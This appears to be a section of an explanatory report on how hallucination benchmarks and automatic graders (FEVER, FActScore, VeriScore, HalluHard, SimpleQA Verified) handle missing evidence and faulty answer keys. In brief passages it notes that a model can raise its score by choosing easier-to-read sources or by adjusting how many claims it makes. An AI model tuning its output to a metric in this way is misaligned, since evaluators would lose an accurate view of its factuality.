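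Models seem to handle damaged images worse than missing ones. In the 2026 test of altered images described earlier, Madhusudhan and colleagues found that, under an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 abstained on only 4.9% of unanswerable exam questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%. The models tended to abstain when evidence was absent but tried to interpret evidence that was degraded or contradictory. The 4.9% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 9% because the questions, prompts and grading differ. The test also detected abstentions by searching for set phrases, so it could have missed objections in unusual wording.

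A prompt that described the consequences of wrong answers raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 37.2% for GPT-5 and 41.7% for Claude. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8% for GPT-5 and from 60.7% to 59.7% for Claude. With the ordinary prompt, adding a second component to check each answer raised Claude's abstention on unanswerable questions to 82.9% but cut its accuracy on answerable ones to 38.2%.

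## When the grader lacks evidence or the answer key is wrong

A model that writes several paragraphs makes dozens of statements, and no answer key covers them all. The grader has to search for evidence, and that search can fail just as a model's can. When there is an answer key, it may be wrong or out of date. In either case, the grader may count an error that the model did not make.

### Three verdicts or two

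*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 claims for testing systems that check facts against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim "supported" if sentences in Wikipedia give strong reason to believe it, "refuted" if they give strong reason to think it false, or "not enough info" if nothing in Wikipedia settles it.

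Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info". Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, which many people would take as a refutation, but a person can hold two citizenships. A sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship would have justified "refuted".

An annotator may also choose "Not enough info" because they missed relevant evidence. Expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for relevant sentences for 1% of the claims. The regular annotators had recorded only 72% of the sentences that the experts found. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a partial remedy. When competing systems found evidence that the dataset lacked, the organisers had it checked and added it to the test set.

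Some later evaluations merge the last two verdicts. *TRUE* (2022), which compares methods for checking whether a text is consistent with its source, counts both refuted and unsettled claims as "inconsistent". This is reasonable for a summary, which shouldn't add anything to the original. But if the aim is to find false statements, merging the verdicts hides how many there are. In FEVER's training data, 54% of the claims that would count as inconsistent have the verdict "not enough info", which means Wikipedia doesn't refute them.

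A grader with only two verdicts, like a model under forced answering, can't abstain when the evidence is insufficient. In the usual design, it always decides against the model being graded in such cases.

### Grading a long reply

Automatic graders usually check a long reply in three steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into short claims. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, discovered polonium in 1898" becomes one claim about her birthplace and one about the discovery.
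2. A program searches for evidence about each claim.
3. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach by checking biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the replies in which it doesn't abstain. SAFE (2024) instead runs five Google searches for each claim and reads the short extracts that Google displays, but not the pages themselves. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses Google's extracts but tries to ignore opinions, advice and fiction.

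All three methods count a claim against the model if the search finds nothing. Their reported agreement with people was measured in different ways. The SAFE figure comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of replies with citations.

| Method | Evidence | Verdict if nothing is found | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Not supported | Two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels; the automatic version estimated human-graded scores with an error below 2% |
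| SAFE | Google extracts | Not supported | 81.8% with people on whether a cited source supports a claim |
| VeriScore | Up to 10 Google results | Unsupported | Three annotators all agreed on 82% of 50 claims |

Agreement between graders doesn't show that their verdict is correct. Two people who find nothing about a claim on a Wikipedia page will agree that the page doesn't support it, even if the claim is true.

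Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that annotators had marked as not supported. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, annotators relied on the page as a whole, often because it omitted something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. For example, PerplexityAI claimed that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. This omission is reasonable evidence against the claim, since such pages usually list major roles and cast members. In another case, an omission misled an annotator about whether Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, because that fact appears on the newspaper's page but not on his.

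Song and colleagues first had annotators sort 320 claims extracted by GPT-4 into three groups. The annotators judged that search results supported 176 (55%), contradicted nine (2.8%) and left 135 (42.2%) unresolved. Because contradictions were rare, the last two groups were then merged as "unsupported". A two-way grader that counts unsupported claims as errors would give this sample an error rate of 45%, although the search results contradicted only one in 16 of those claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupported claim may not be a hallucination. For example, they searched extensively for evidence that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, and found nothing for or against it.

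VeriScore also affects a model's incentive to leave out facts it is unsure of. Its score for a reply is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of claims that the evidence supports. *R* is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, up to a maximum of 1. *K* is the median number of claims in the models' replies to similar prompts. If *K* is 20, a reply with ten claims, all supported, has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, for a score of 0.67. Adding ten more supported claims and eight unsupported ones raises the score to 0.83. FActScore has the opposite incentive because it ignores *R*, so a model can raise its score by stating only what it is sure of.

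These methods remain in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps FActScore's assumption that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore that still sorts claims into supported and unsupported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. A stronger model may search better and misread less, but it still has to label claims without evidence as either supported or unsupported.

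### What unresolved claims do to the error rate

Suppose a reply contains 100 claims. The grader finds evidence that supports 80 and contradicts 5, and can't resolve the other 15. A two-way grader reports an error rate of 20%. If the other verdicts are right, the true rate is

(5 + 15*q*) / 100

where *q* is the share of the unresolved claims that are false. The true rate could be anything from 5%, if all 15 are true, to 20%, if all are false.

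The range is wider for obscure subjects because the grader finds less evidence about them. The table compares three hypothetical subjects with the same number of contradicted claims.

| Subject | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved | Reported error rate | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 92 | 5 | 3 | 8% | 5% to 8% |
| Less well known | 80 | 5 | 15 | 20% | 5% to 20% |
| Obscure | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 5% to 50% |

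The reported rate rises from 8% to 50%, although the grader has found no more false claims. Some of the rise may still be real, because models also know less about obscure subjects. ChatGPT's score on Min and colleagues' FActScore fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least often. FActScore can't show how much of this fall came from false claims and how much from Wikipedia's thinner coverage.

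Merging the "contradicted" and "unresolved" verdicts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model's reply has 85 supported claims, 12 contradicted ones and 3 unresolved. Its reported error rate is 15%, lower than the first model's 20%. But its true error rate is at least 12%, while the first model's could be as low as 5%.

Dropping the unresolved claims in the 100-claim example would give an error rate of 5 in 85, or 5.9%, which is accurate only if the unresolved claims are false about as often as the others. Evaluators can narrow the range by checking a random sample of the unresolved claims by hand. If 40% of the sample were false, the estimated error rate for all 100 claims would be 11%.

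The choice of evidence source can also affect a grader's verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. The resulting counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported claims. *FactAlign* describes the effect of the change as very small. One would expect the lower correlation if some claims have evidence on the web but not on Wikipedia, though other differences between the graders could also contribute.

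### Checking the model's own citations

HalluHard, published in February 2026, prompts the model to cite a source wherever it states a fact. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

Outside programming, the grader samples up to five claims per reply. For each claim, it first checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, then whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the test requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim failed the second check.

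This grader can open full pages and PDFs, and it runs up to five searches, stopping when it decides it has enough evidence. This fixes some of SAFE's mistakes. For example, SAFE rejected a claim about rare particle decays because Google's extracts didn't show the passage in a physics review that supported it. On more than 120 claims from ten replies about research, Fan and colleagues found that their grader agreed with people 97.0% of the time about whether a source existed and 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim. Two people working independently agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time on the same two questions.

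Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest of the 17 configurations tested. Web search lowered the rate for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 from 53.8% to 38.2%. These averages combine different units, because the programming figure is the share of whole replies with at least one invented package, function or installation command.

The results for research questions show which check the models failed. In the table, the third column is the total minus the second.

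| Model | Source missing or details wrong | Real source, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the invented sources for both models, but only Claude became much less likely to attach an unsupported claim to a real one. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs the models couldn't open. A model can therefore improve its score by choosing sources that are easier to read.

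Outside programming, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply to a research question reappeared later in the conversation.

### Sources that cannot be found or opened

HalluHard treats a source that the grader can't find differently from one that it can't open. Under the instructions for legal questions, a claim counts as a hallucination if the grader finds no matching source or can't tell which of several sources the model meant. It doesn't count as one if a technical problem, such as a blocked page, a timeout or a "page not found" error, prevents the check. The instructions for research and medical questions are similar.

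Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinations by the number of "extracted and verifiable claims", but they don't specify whether that total includes claims whose sources won't open. If 30 of 100 claims are hallucinations and another 10 have sources that won't open, the rate is 30% with those 10 included and 33% without them. Not counting such claims as hallucinations could also excuse some invented citations, since a made-up web address usually produces a "page not found" error. The problem affected nearly all the evidence for Gemini because the grader couldn't open the links that Gemini's search tool returned. Fan and colleagues therefore left out Gemini's results with search, which is better than counting every claim as either right or wrong.

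When the grader can't find evidence for a claim, the claim still counts against the model. In one legal example, the grader found the court decision that a model had cited but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers, so it rejected the citation and the result was recorded as the model's error. A person checked the numbers and found that they were correct.

### Is an unsupported citation an error?

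Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim without support, so a true claim can count as one. This definition is easier to defend in HalluHard than in FActScore. When a model's answer cites a source, it includes a second claim, that the source supports the first. If a lawyer cites a case for a rule that the case doesn't contain, the citation is wrong even if the rule is good law, and it will mislead a reader who relies on it. In FActScore, Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia as the evidence, and the model's output included no claim that Wikipedia supported it.

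The defence has limits. HalluHard's prompts require citations even from models without search, which may recall a fact but not its source. The instructions push these models toward citing something, though this isn't strictly forced answering, because the grader doesn't penalise a model for saying it would need to check a source. The grader can also be very strict. It rejected one reference that the human annotators accepted, because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The page number was wrong, but that doesn't mean the model invented the article.

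Readers can easily mistake a rate of unsupported citations for a rate of false statements. The Decoder's article on HalluHard, *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, states that Claude Opus 4.5 with search produced "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases". In the test, about 30% of the model's sampled claims (or whole replies, in programming) failed the checks, but some of those claims may be true.

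### When the answer key is wrong

The grader doesn't need to search for evidence on short questions because it has a reference answer. But if that answer is wrong, the grader penalises correct responses and rewards any that repeat the mistake. If a key gave 1889 as the year Curie discovered polonium, the grader would mark the true year, 1898, as incorrect.

An outdated key has the same effect. A grader using a 2021 key for the earlier question about the British monarch would now mark "Charles III" as an error. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk in FACTS Parametric by using only questions that ask about unchanging facts or specify a date.

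A faulty key can also penalise a justified abstention. If reliable sources disagree, the best reply may be that the answer is uncertain, but a key with a single answer gives that reply no credit. One SimpleQA question asks how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television show *Severance*. The key says seven. One model replied that Burt had been there a long time but the show never gives an exact number. If the model is right, it has corrected a false premise and deserves full credit. If the key is right, the model has missed a fact. A grader that sees only the key can't tell the difference. (Wrong "unanswerable" labels, described earlier, cause the reverse problem by penalising correct answers.)

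*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed at each stage. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Stage | Questions left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Repeated sources and near-duplicate questions removed | 2,664 | 54.4 |
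| Questions removed because of web publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Topics and types of answer balanced | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Questions with conflicting sources removed | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Acceptable ranges added to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the removed questions did not have wrong answers. For example, 119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded, which gave that subject too much weight. Haas and colleagues removed 145 questions in checks for conflicting sources and corrected some of the remaining answers and links. They also fixed dates in the key that were more or less precise than the question required.

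Adding acceptable ranges raised the score by 1.9 points on the same set of questions. The original grader marked a model wrong for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, when the answer key listed 2,111,578. The new key accepts answers within about 5% for very large quantities and about 1% for medium ones, but requires exact answers for small counts.

Resolving conflicts and adding ranges raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points in total. The final score is close to the original only because Haas and colleagues then removed questions that all the leading models had answered correctly. The similar scores therefore don't show that faults in the key were unimportant.

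The 145 questions were 12% of those left at that stage, far more than the roughly 3% of faulty questions that Wei and colleagues estimated for the full set. Haas and colleagues used a broader test for faults, which included disagreements between sources. Their earlier choices may also have concentrated the faults, because when several questions overlapped, they preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong key looks like a very hard question, because models that know the right answer are marked wrong.

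Across 13 models, the average difference between the two versions was only about 0.3 points, but individual models moved more. On the new version, o4-mini rose from 20.5 to 23.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 23.1 to 18.7, which reversed their order. The cleaner key could explain this, but so could keeping questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, which may have put its successor at a disadvantage.

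Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5's reasoning version scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search. If 3% of the questions are faulty, as estimated, and the model failed all of them, they account for about three fifths of its apparent errors. Evaluators can find many such questions by rechecking the key wherever several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key's. They should also recheck a random sample of the replies marked correct, because a false answer can match a wrong key.
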